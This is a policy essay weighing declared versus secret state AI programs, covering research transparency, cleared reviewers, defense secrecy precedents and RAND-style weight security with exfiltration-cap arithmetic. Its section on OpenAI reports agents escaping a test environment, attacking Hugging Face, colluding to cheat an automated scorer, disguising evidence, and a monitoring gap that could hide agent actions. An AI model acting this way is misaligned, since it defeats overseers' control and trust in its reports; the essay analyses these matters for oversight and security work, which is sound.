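The AI Futures Project went much further in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of how governments could handle superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo names "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

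The plan rests on an agreement between the United States and China to develop AI slowly and safely. Each government must be able to verify the other's compliance without relying on trust. The plan also requires enough security to keep the weights from the most capable states. It calls for the public to keep access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading about one. The plan compares four regimes that could meet these conditions.

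| Regime | Who can see the research | What stays guarded | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone, almost immediately | Weights, a large part of the training data and a few other items | Hidden projects can use the published methods |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site; outsiders may get redacted reports | Weights, and any methods that the redactions remove | Few people can examine the safety evidence, and researchers carry methods out in their heads |
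| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and may not send information out | Weights and methods | Everyone else has to trust the auditors |
| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research to see | Weights of existing models | Nobody may train new frontier models |

The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency for as long as the agreement allows new training. Companies would still own and run their data centers, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure the sites logged their activity. Some data centers would only run approved models for customers, while those used for research would sort their information into three databases.

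An opaque internal database would hold the weights, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it works, and some of the training data and settings. No one, including the company's own researchers, could look into it directly. A transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' chains of thought, and only people inside the guarded site could read it directly. A public database would record whatever entered or left the site. Anyone could ask for material from the transparent internal database, and the answer would go into the public one, subject to a cap on how much data could leave the site.

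Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the research data centers. They could run experiments on a half-trained model, or ask an AI to analyze the training records, with the same access as the company's staff. A university scientist could therefore study a model closely without receiving a copy of it. In one respect this is stricter than letting trusted employees handle the weights, because nobody has a copy that they could take away.

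### Why the plan fears bad rules more than hidden projects

Publishing the methods helps covert AI projects that would breach the agreement, but keeping them secret leaves regulators and the public poorly informed. The plan treats poor regulation as the greater danger.

Under the agreement, officials would have to decide which abilities were too dangerous to build, which algorithms to ban and when a safety measure was worth its cost. If the research stayed secret, the only technical experts who knew the latest evidence would work for the regulated companies. The government could share the research with academics and rival companies. A rival has reason to report a competitor's recklessness, but all the companies have an interest in weak rules, and the government might pick the wrong academics. Publication would let anyone write a risk analysis and others find its errors.

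The project also doubts that anyone could keep the methods secret, since researchers can memorize them, and it expects some to leak under any regime that allows research. It would therefore slow the discovery of new methods, so that fewer exist to leak, and get most progress from more computing power.

Openness would also give companies less reason to pursue dangerous methods. Many researchers value the readable chain of thought because it lets people check how a model reached an answer. A company might still develop a model that reasons in numbers people can't read, because it fears a competitor will do so first. If companies could see each other's research, they would know whether anyone was developing such a model, and none could keep the advantage for long. Public training records would also make it harder for a company or government to give a model a hidden loyalty.

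The plan has several acknowledged drawbacks. Published methods would help covert projects. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehavior, because they could no longer keep the results private. The leading companies would lose much of their advantage over competitors, and large parts of the American executive branch would object to showing research to a geopolitical rival.

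Publication is also irreversible, whereas a state can release a classified method later. Someone might use a newly published method to make open-weight models already in circulation much more dangerous.

The plan's main limit as a model for a single state is that it depends on a reciprocal agreement. American and Chinese auditors would work on site in both countries, so each side would see the other's research in return for showing its own. A state that pledged on its own to publish its methods would get nothing in return, and its rivals could use its discoveries in programs it had no means of checking. That state would still have the argument for better-informed regulators, but it would also have much stronger reasons to guard its methods, as Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal allows.

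### Cleared reviewers as an alternative

Someone who favors classification can agree that a few dozen insiders are too few to scrutinize the program and still see no need to tell the public anything. The government could give security clearances to several hundred scientists and ask them to look for flaws in the safety case. It could also brief selected legislators and send inspectors into the laboratories, as governments do with secret weapons programs. These people could see more than any public critic, including the training code and the details of dangerous abilities. If they can scrutinize the program as well as public critics could, the need for scrutiny is no reason to declare it.

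The Manhattan Project offers some support. Before the first atomic test, a few physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues calculated in secret, and correctly, that it would not. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than about three in a million. Kokotajlo uses the same episode as a warning. The physicists had well-tested equations, whereas an AGI project would have to settle similarly important questions with fewer calculations and more speculation. A small group's judgment deserves less confidence when the answer cannot be calculated.

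Adding reviewers could make a flaw much more likely to be found. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 30 reviewers have about a 26% chance of catching it between them, and 300 have about a 95% chance. A government could in principle clear 300 people, but their mistakes may not be independent, because people who have the same employer, training and evidence tend to miss the same things. A cleared group would need to include people who disagreed with the project's leaders and with one another. Clearance rules would also exclude some suitable experts, just as they would exclude some staff.

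Kokotajlo doubts that a government would give security clearances to enough experts. He expects the White House to hesitate because each additional expert might leak. He also expects the project's leaders to tell the president early, for their own protection. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already approved it would be inclined to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to judge the safety case and would have a security reason to avoid outside advice.

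These are predictions about how officials would behave, and a law could prevent some of that behavior. It could set a minimum number of reviewers, let the legislature choose some of them, and protect reviewers from dismissal. Giving them a way to warn people without clearances would be harder. A legislator who learned of a danger in a classified briefing could press the agency privately, but could not explain the problem to voters or ask an uncleared scientist whether the agency's answer made sense.

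### What outside reviewers found at OpenAI

There is little public evidence on how well cleared reviewers would perform in a state AI program, but outsiders have reviewed private developers under confidentiality rules. The best-known case followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it meant to be isolated.

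Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many also tried to disguise evidence of cheating in their records, though the investigators found few signs that they wanted to deceive people.

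OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI's report covered the whole two months of the incident in 38 pages, while the outside report spent 91 pages on a much shorter period and described in more detail how the agents had coordinated. The outsiders, who took no payment from OpenAI, therefore added to what the company told the public.

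OpenAI's report also weakens the assumption that people with full access will act on what they see. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, that the models had reached the open internet. The company acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody can say whether outsiders would have responded faster, but the insiders had some information and still failed to prevent the attack.

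The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the terms, restricted the work mostly to a single week of the agents' activity and let the researchers read the records only in its offices, for six days in total. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, told The Indian Express that their view of the incident changed in big ways over that time, and that they learned about the complex way the agents organized themselves only on the last day. The researchers used AI models to help them get through more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and these models often accepted the agents' own explanations too readily. Greenblatt adds that the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans for repair.

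Other people could object to these limits only because the report was public. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, in which the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. Representative Suhas Subramanyam believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

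Three investigators did the work with confidential access, and OpenAI published neither its weights nor its training methods, so the case does not show that a program has to be open to everyone. Such a report can also be useful despite redactions, because the investigators can tell readers whether the missing material mattered. In the opening of this report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, includes a similar statement.

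A second exercise at OpenAI comes closer to review by cleared experts. METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside the company between July 21 and August 11, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, but they worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Someone who could only read public documents or query the model would have been unlikely to find it. For some kinds of flaw, then, one reviewer with good inside access may find more than thousands of outside users.

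The public learned much less from this exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company remove sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier reviews, they had no independent right to disclose the redactions. The confidential access helped OpenAI improve its security, but everyone else had to trust the company's statement that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, because the reviewers had not verified this.

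Reviewers who depend on a developer for access may also hesitate to criticize it. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post it published. The investigators noted in the August report that their work depends on good relationships with companies. Cleared scientists would be in a similar position if the agency that ran the program also decided who kept a clearance.

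Confidentiality can also reduce the quality of the analysis. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information behind the *Frontier Risk Report*. When they could talk to more of their peers, new considerations and ways of looking at the evidence came up. A compartment would limit a cleared panel's discussions and weaken its analysis in the same way, perhaps permanently.

METR has since asked for stronger arrangements, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. A government could grant that access to cleared people while keeping the weights and methods from everyone else.

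Cleared reviewers can therefore do much of the technical work, and some of it better than the public could. A state could partly make up for what they lack by giving them a legal right to publish their main conclusions, the limits of what they examined and a statement on whether the redactions matter. That right has little value in a program whose existence is secret, because even a heavily redacted report would reveal the program, and if no report appeared, nobody outside would know that one was missing.

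## Public programs with secret contents in defense and intelligence

The United States has long run weapons and intelligence programs that it publicly acknowledges but does not describe in detail. They offer a practical test of whether a state can declare an AI program and still keep its contents secret. The record is fairly clear about what the government withheld, but much less clear about whether spies obtained it anyway, because governments seldom disclose such thefts.

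### Three kinds of special access program

Some defense secrets get more protection than a Top Secret label provides. The government puts them in a special access program, which limits them to people it has individually approved. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows this when a statute requires it, or when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary security is not enough. Officials must keep the number of approved people to a minimum, and each person must contribute to running or overseeing the program.

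The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines three categories of program. In an acknowledged program, the program's existence is known but details such as technologies, materials and techniques stay classified. In an unacknowledged program, officials may not confirm that it exists to anyone without authorization. A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

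| | Acknowledged | Unacknowledged | Waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Budget | Often public in part | Hidden, usually inside larger totals | Hidden, usually inside larger totals |
| Purpose | Usually public in general terms | Secret | Secret |
| Technical details | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Who in Congress may know | Members of the defense and intelligence committees, within each committee's field | The same members | The chair and senior minority member of each committee concerned, with a few staff |

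A waiver changes what Congress learns about a program, but the public knows nothing about it either way. Budget documents still give totals for "Classified Programs" by military department, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, though these totals may leave out some classified spending. Taxpayers can see that billions go to such programs, but not what any of them is for.

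The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section requires the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees by March 1 each year, with a short description of each program in the budget, its milestones and its past costs. For a waived program, the secretary can leave information out of the report but must give it to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, along with the reason for the waiver. There are four such committees, counting the two defense appropriations subcommittees, so the law guarantees the information to eight legislators out of 535. The department's own rules also give the leaders of the two intelligence committees access for intelligence programs.

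Legislators outside these committees can ask to see a program that has no waiver, but their personal staff cannot. Contractors may not give protected material to any member of Congress without approval from the office that manages the programs. If the same policy covered an AI company, an engineer worried about a model could not give protected evidence to a legislator without that approval.

The U.S. Air Force's *Special Access Programs* (1995) reserved special controls for "core secrets", meaning anything whose exposure would cause a failure the program could not recover from, and left the rest to ordinary classification. An unacknowledged program's existence counted as a core secret, so officials could put every fact about the program under special controls. The weights of a frontier model would easily fit this definition, but it is much less clear whether the fact that a government is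 training one would also fit.

An acknowledged program comes close to what a non-secrecy pledge would require, but the Defense Department's definition requires only that the program's existence be known. A government could acknowledge a program under a meaningless nickname and keep its purpose secret, whereas a declared program must also make its sponsor and purpose public.

### The B-21 bomber

Aschenbrenner compares the secrets of frontier AI to the blueprints of the B-21, a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman builds for the Air Force. Roll Call's *How Senators Quietly Voted to Keep Bomber Costs Secret* (2016) describes the B-21 as an acknowledged special access program. Aschenbrenner's standard for protecting AI therefore comes from a publicly declared program.

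The B-21 program is also well publicized. The Air Force unveiled the aircraft at a public ceremony and posts a fact sheet about it. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force, Northrop Grumman break ground on B-21 Raider facility* that the two broke ground in October 2026 on a final assembly plant of more than a million square feet in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force B-21 Raider Long-Range Strike Bomber* (2021) lists much of what was and was not public at the time, and later announcements have disclosed some of what was not.

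| | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and sponsor | The Air Force runs the program, Northrop Grumman builds the aircraft, and seven other companies are major suppliers | Which part each supplier makes |
| Scale and place | Factory, planned bases, minimum fleet of 100, target price, yearly budget requests | Total number planned, and how many aircraft each year's money buys |
| Capabilities and uses | Nuclear and conventional strikes inside defended airspace | Range, weapons, sensors, and how hard the aircraft is to detect |
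| Methods | A "flying wing" shape similar to that of the older B-2 | Size, structure and engines, as of 2021 |

The Air Force published one of these figures, a target price of $550 million per aircraft in 2010 dollars, so that the competing manufacturers would limit their designs to fit it.

The Air Force refused to publish the value of the development contract it awarded in 2015 for the B-21 bomber. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, wrote a disclosure requirement into the 2016 defense bill, but his committee voted 19 to 7 against him. Senator Bill Nelson, who led the opposition, said he did not want enemies to work out the plane's weight and materials from its price. General David Goldfein told the committee that an aircraft's cost is correlated with its weight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cordial Beginnings*. The same magazine's *Avoiding Connect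 the Dots by Classifying Cost* reports a broader concern from Lieutenant General Arnold Bunch that people might combine unclassified facts to learn something the Air Force wanted to keep secret.

McCain complained that taxpayers could not see how the government spent their money. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association found the secrecy puzzling because the Air Force had already released the average price per aircraft and other major cost figures. It had also published the full estimated cost of a new nuclear cruise missile, another acknowledged special access program. Both chambers passed bills requiring disclosure of the B-21's total cost, but the final version dropped the requirement. In 2021 the Air Force nevertheless estimated that developing, buying and operating 100 of the bombers over 30 years would cost at least $203 billion, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The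 future Air Force Northrop Grumman B-21 stealth strategic bomber* (2021).

Bunch's worry was reasonable. Air & Space Forces Magazine published the Air Force's planned budget requests for buying B-21s, which reached about $5.02 billion for 2027, and noted that the number of aircraft was classified. It also converted the target price per aircraft to about $729 million in current dollars. Dividing the 2027 request by that price gives roughly seven aircraft. Military Times' *US Air Force accelerates B-21 Raider production, projects 2027 fielding* (2026) cites earlier published estimates of about seven a year at full production. The calculation is crude, since early aircraft usually cost more and the money may pay for other things, but it is easy to do. Similarly, if a government published the number of chips at an AI site and the length of a training run, a rival could estimate how much computing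 power had gone into the model.

The B-21 also shows that an announcement can leave out a large part of a program. In 2014, when the Air Force was about to invite bids, the Congressional Research Service noticed that planned spending looked more like that of an aircraft already entering production. It suspected that much of the development had already taken place in classified budgets (Aftergood, 2014, *New USAF Bomber Already Under Development, Says CRS*). The Air Force later confirmed that both competing designs were unusually far advanced before it chose a winner. It also describes the B-21 as part of a "family of systems", some of which it has not identified. A state could likewise announce an AI program and do its most important work in a hidden companion project, so a pledge would have to cover companion projects too.

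### What the government printed about the atomic bomb

The United States published a technical history of the Manhattan Project less than a week after bombing Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote the history, known as the Smyth Report. General Groves had commissioned it in 1944, and the physicist Richard Tolman oversaw its security review.

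The reviewers used written rules. A piece of information first had to be worth publishing, either because readers needed it to understand the project as a whole or because it would really help American scientists. It then had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- competent scientists generally knew it already;
- they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, once they also knew that the project had succeeded;
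- it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs;
- a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Under the last condition, the government could release anything a small team could soon discover for itself, because hiding it would gain little time. The condition about success reflects the fact that Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb would work.

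The rules let Smyth explain nuclear fission, name the main sites, and describe the ways the project had separated uranium and produced plutonium. The report did not mention implosion, the Nagasaki bomb's technique of crushing a plutonium core with explosives. It also left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and detailed engineering. In a foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without authorization faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

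Smyth's report informed the public and helped to enforce secrecy. Groves expected journalists to press thousands of former project workers for details once the bomb was public, and an official account would show those workers exactly how much they could say. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens bore the final responsibility for national policy and needed information to exercise it. He addressed the report to scientists and engineers who could explain the subject to everyone else.

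Critics charged that the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union by showing which of several expensive routes to a bomb had worked. The Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation, which suggests it found the book useful. Unlike documents from spies, a published book could go to ordinary engineers without exposing a source.

But the Soviet leadership already had better information. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including the implosion design that the Smyth Report left out. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, largely copied the American one. The Smyth Report was not the source of the design, though it may have saved Soviet engineers an unknown amount of time.

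The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, shows how little a government can do to withdraw information after publishing it. The first version contained a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, which was omitted from the edition Princeton University Press published that September. The Soviet translation included the sentence, so the deletion had failed and may even have drawn attention to it.

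### Admissions that came decades later

The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, dates from 1961. The government did not officially admit that the agency existed until September 1992, when it announced the agency's name, mission and leaders but kept the budget and the details of the satellites secret. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 pictures that satellites had taken between 1960 and 1972, along with information about the Corona system, which had produced most of them and was by then long out of date.

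The agency could therefore admit its existence without revealing its current methods. For the previous 31 years, though, it had been the kind of program that a non-secrecy pledge would forbid. Acknowledging the agency also did not guarantee good oversight. In 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that they had not properly understood the cost of its new headquarters, which was more than $300 million. Agency officials replied that they had given Congress the figures. The senators could argue about this in public, which would have been difficult while the agency's existence was secret.

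The United States has disclosed the size of its nuclear arsenal while keeping its warhead designs secret. In 2010 it announced that it had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. Other governments can infer something about American intentions from such a total, but not how to build a warhead. The Trump administration declined to release updated totals in 2019 and 2020, and the Biden administration resumed publication in 2021 with a figure of 3,750. Because a government can stop releasing updates whenever it likes, a promise to publish a number means little without a schedule.

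### Where the comparison with AI fails

A spy who copied every drawing of the B-21 would still need factories, specialized materials and years of practice to build the bomber, whereas stolen model weights are ready to run. This is a reason to guard weights more closely than drawings, but it does not by itself justify hiding the AI program.

AI methods are also easier to carry away than most aircraft secrets, some of which lie in precise manufacturing, but people can carry away aircraft secrets too. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had helped design the exhaust system of the B-2, later used his knowledge of stealth to help China design a cruise missile nozzle. He had already passed on that knowledge when an American court sentenced him to 32 years in prison in 2011.

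Smyth's rules would be hard to apply to such methods. A team of 15 good researchers might rediscover many training ideas within a year if they had enough chips, but no college laboratory has the computing power of a frontier developer. Reviewers would have to decide how much computing power to assume, and their answer would determine how many methods counted as secrets worth keeping. They would also be deciding during a race, whereas Groves published after his project had succeeded, when the United States was the only country with a bomb.

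Northrop Grumman sells the B-21 to one buyer, which can keep the aircraft's performance secret and choose who works on it, whereas AI companies sell access to millions of people and employ researchers who publish papers and change jobs. A government that trained a model for its own use, with cleared staff and no outside customers, could follow the B-21's example fairly closely. Imposing those rules on a company whose business depends on public products would be much harder.

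The B-21 is an awkward precedent for supporters of a declared AI program as well, because the Air Force conceals what the aircraft can do. Kokotajlo wants AI developers to publish what their systems can do. A bomber's range matters mainly to the people who plan to use it or shoot it down, but people outside an AI program would have reason to know if its system could deceive its operators or help someone build a biological weapon.

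## Whether hiding a program makes its weights harder to steal

A rival that does not know an AI program exists cannot plan to steal its weights. The protection this secrecy gives depends on how thieves reach weights and how many defenses would fail once the program became known.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are digital, such as exploiting software flaws or using stolen passwords. In others, the attacker bribes an employee, tampers with equipment before delivery, enters the building, or picks up the faint signals that machines give off as they work. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Strong defenses against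 one group do not make up for gaps in another, so a developer with excellent encryption can still have its weights stolen by a bribed engineer.

RAND also divides attackers into five classes according to their resources and abilities, and defines a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
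| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, company insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of the weights while chips use them, four layers |
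| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for most work, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The top two classes differ largely in how much a state cares about the target. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but even the most capable states run only a handful at top priority. A top-priority operation could involve the equivalent of 1,000 specialists working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

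RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

Developers publish little about how well they guard their weights, but the available evidence indicates that they are well short of SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard in Anthropic's policy at the time, which called for protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and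 state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. That is close to SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to protect against theft by states, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

In the more recent Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. OpenAI, a leading developer, had misjudged how well it had isolated its own systems, and isolation is central to SL5. The agents did not escape from a store of weights, so the incident does not show where the company falls on RAND's scale.

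### The draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for the top security level. Their SL5 Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It is written for a developer that is close to automating AI research and would gain more from using its model in-house than from selling access.

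| Group | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Site | Sealed rooms built to American rules for the most sensitive classified material, interlocking double doors, shielding against stray signals, no wireless devices |
| Network | No connection to outside networks, separate enclaves for the weights, a hardware cap on data leaving each enclave |
| Hardware | AI chips that can shut out the computer they are attached to, run only approved code, encrypt what they send each other and resist tampering |
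| Staff | Five grades of vetting and monitoring, constant escort for anyone below the top grade, two authorized people present at all times in guarded areas |
| Supply chain | Continuous checks on suppliers, several suppliers where possible, inspection for counterfeits and tampering, screening of all outside data |

The draft adds to existing government security rules without restating them, so an operator would need most of those rules too. It gives no figure for the cap on outgoing data and contains no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out. It also offers no way to serve the public, because the protected network has no publicly accessible parts.

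Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against a hostile state, and say operators may need the government's help. They call reliably detecting poisoned data an open research problem. Current AI chips also lack adequate protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack.

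None of the measures in the draft requires an operator to hide the program. This is only weak evidence that hiding is unnecessary, because the draft is incomplete. A better test is how much protection each measure would lose if everyone knew the program existed.

### A lock whose design anyone can read

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote what became a rule in cryptography, that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Many people have to know a cipher's design, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, whereas an army can change a key in minutes. The United States published the design of its Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001 and still approves it for Top Secret information.

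Some protections for weights already work even when their design is public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* openly describes a design for SL5 sites that run finished models. The design uses data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. A spy who reads about the diode still can't send data backwards through it. Encryption and chips that accept only code signed with a secret key also keep working when outsiders know how they are designed.

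Kerckhoffs's rule is less useful for defenses that have no key to change. It would help an attacker to know when a guard patrols, where an alarm is hidden or who holds an encryption key. From SL3 upward, RAND includes decoy systems that lure intruders into revealing themselves, which work only while the intruders believe they are real. From SL4, RAND tells operators to designate the sensitive details of their security system. The rule's warning applies only to defenses that fail once their design is known, so an operator can still withhold the design as an extra obstacle.

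A program's existence is a poor secret to rely on. Thousands of builders, suppliers and employees may need to know about the program or be able to guess that it exists, and the state cannot replace that secret with a new one after a leak.

### What each defense would lose

Announcing a program would not change its network or hardware defenses. A network with no outside connection would remain disconnected, and a chip that rejects unsigned code would still reject it. Secrecy could make secure hardware harder to obtain. Operators have to persuade chip makers to add security features years in advance, before the design is final, and a program that hides from its suppliers would have to make those requests through classified contracts or intermediaries.

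The site's walls, doors and alarms would work equally well whether or not the program was secret, and the shielding is already designed for an attacker who may be close enough to listen. But an attacker who knows the address can rent a building nearby, follow employees home or plan to cut the power. A state may therefore want to withhold details of the site, and it can do so even after admitting that it has a program.

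Publicity matters more for staff. A foreign service that knows about a program can look for people who work there, or send its own candidates when the program advertises jobs. Concealment makes both harder. A declared program can regain some of this advantage by keeping its staff list secret and advertising jobs in general terms, though professional acquaintances may still guess who has joined.

Researchers who stop publishing can also reveal a hidden program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A hidden AI program that recruited well-known researchers would face a similar problem when they stopped publishing and their colleagues asked where they had gone.

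Vetting also leaks information about a program, because the draft standard requires interviews with references for people in its top two grades, and interviewers have to tell a candidate's former colleagues something about why they are being asked. The draft's other staff measures are designed for the case where hostile services find some employees anyway. People in the higher grades must report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and at the top grade nobody may be alone in the guarded areas. These measures matter just as much in a hidden program, because a recruited insider already knows what there is to steal.

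The draft gives some weight to an attacker's ignorance when it discusses the supply chain, quoting American government guidance that buying from several suppliers makes an attacker less likely to identify and target the chain. A publicly known program gives spies a reason to look for its suppliers, but it can still conceal which orders are its own. Neither concealment nor a long list of suppliers helps much with advanced AI chips, because so few companies make them. An attacker may reach a hidden program without knowing it exists, by corrupting a chip during manufacture or by planting poisoned text on the public internet, where any developer might collect it for training.

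### How long the weights would take to leak

The cap on outgoing data is the defense that is easiest to calculate. An enclave holds terabytes of weights but only needs to send out answers and research results, which are much smaller. Hardware can limit the total flow so that a thief who has broken every other defense, and whom nobody has noticed, still needs a long time to get the file out:

**Time to leak = file size ÷ (rate × share the thief can use)**

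A thief who could use all of a one-megabyte-per-second connection would need 11.6 days to copy a one-terabyte model. If legitimate traffic and monitoring left the thief only 1% of the connection, the same theft would take about 3.2 years. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take about 6.3 years to copy and would probably be obsolete by then.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the thief first compresses the two terabytes to a quarter of their size by storing each weight less precisely, which may make the model somewhat worse, the theft takes 1.6 years instead of 6.3. If ten sites each hold a copy behind the same cap, and the thief takes a different tenth of the compressed file from each, the time falls to 58 days. The 1% share is also a guess about how well the operator can spot stolen data inside ordinary traffic. An operator who does not trust that guess can assume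 the thief will get the whole connection, but would then need a cap of about 32 kilobytes per second to protect two terabytes for two years.

Whether a model can work under such a cap depends on how many people use it at once. Language models produce text in tokens, fragments that average about four bytes each in English, so one megabyte per second carries roughly 250,000 tokens per second. That is enough for 5,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each, which might suit a research laboratory but not a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's chain of thought before an answer leaves the enclave.

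The cap would disrupt training more seriously. Developers who train one model across several sites exchange huge amounts of data between them, and under the draft anything over the limit must travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible. RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data in general. Some considered them extremely useful, with little loss of productivity, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

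Even a well-chosen cap only protects against someone slowly sending out a large file, and does not stop anyone from carrying out a drive. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method could pass through a one-megabyte-per-second connection in a hundredth of a second. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, add that methods can also leak in conversation. Distillation is nearly as hard to stop with a cap, because the copier wants the answers that the connection exists to deliver. A billion tokens come to about four gigabytes, which would take little more than an hour to send at the same speed. A cap also does not stop a saboteur inside the site, who does not need to send anything out.

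Announcing the program would not change any of the numbers in the formula. It might lead more thieves to try the connection, but each would have to wait just as long.

### What thieves have taken

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to The Cipher Brief, prosecutors said that he spent a year, starting in May 2022, copying the files to a private cloud account while he secretly worked for two technology companies in China. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office so that he would appear to be there while he was in China. Google detected unauthorized uploads in December 2023. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, as Fox News reported in *Google engineer stole AI secrets for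 China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*.

Hiding Google's AI work from the public would not have hidden it from Ding, because Google had hired him to help with it. Secrecy might have made him less attractive to the Chinese company that offered him a job as chief technology officer, since his experience at Google would have been harder to verify. An isolated network would have blocked the uploads, and closer monitoring might have caught him sooner. A cap on outgoing data would have done little, because he took technical documents and not weights.

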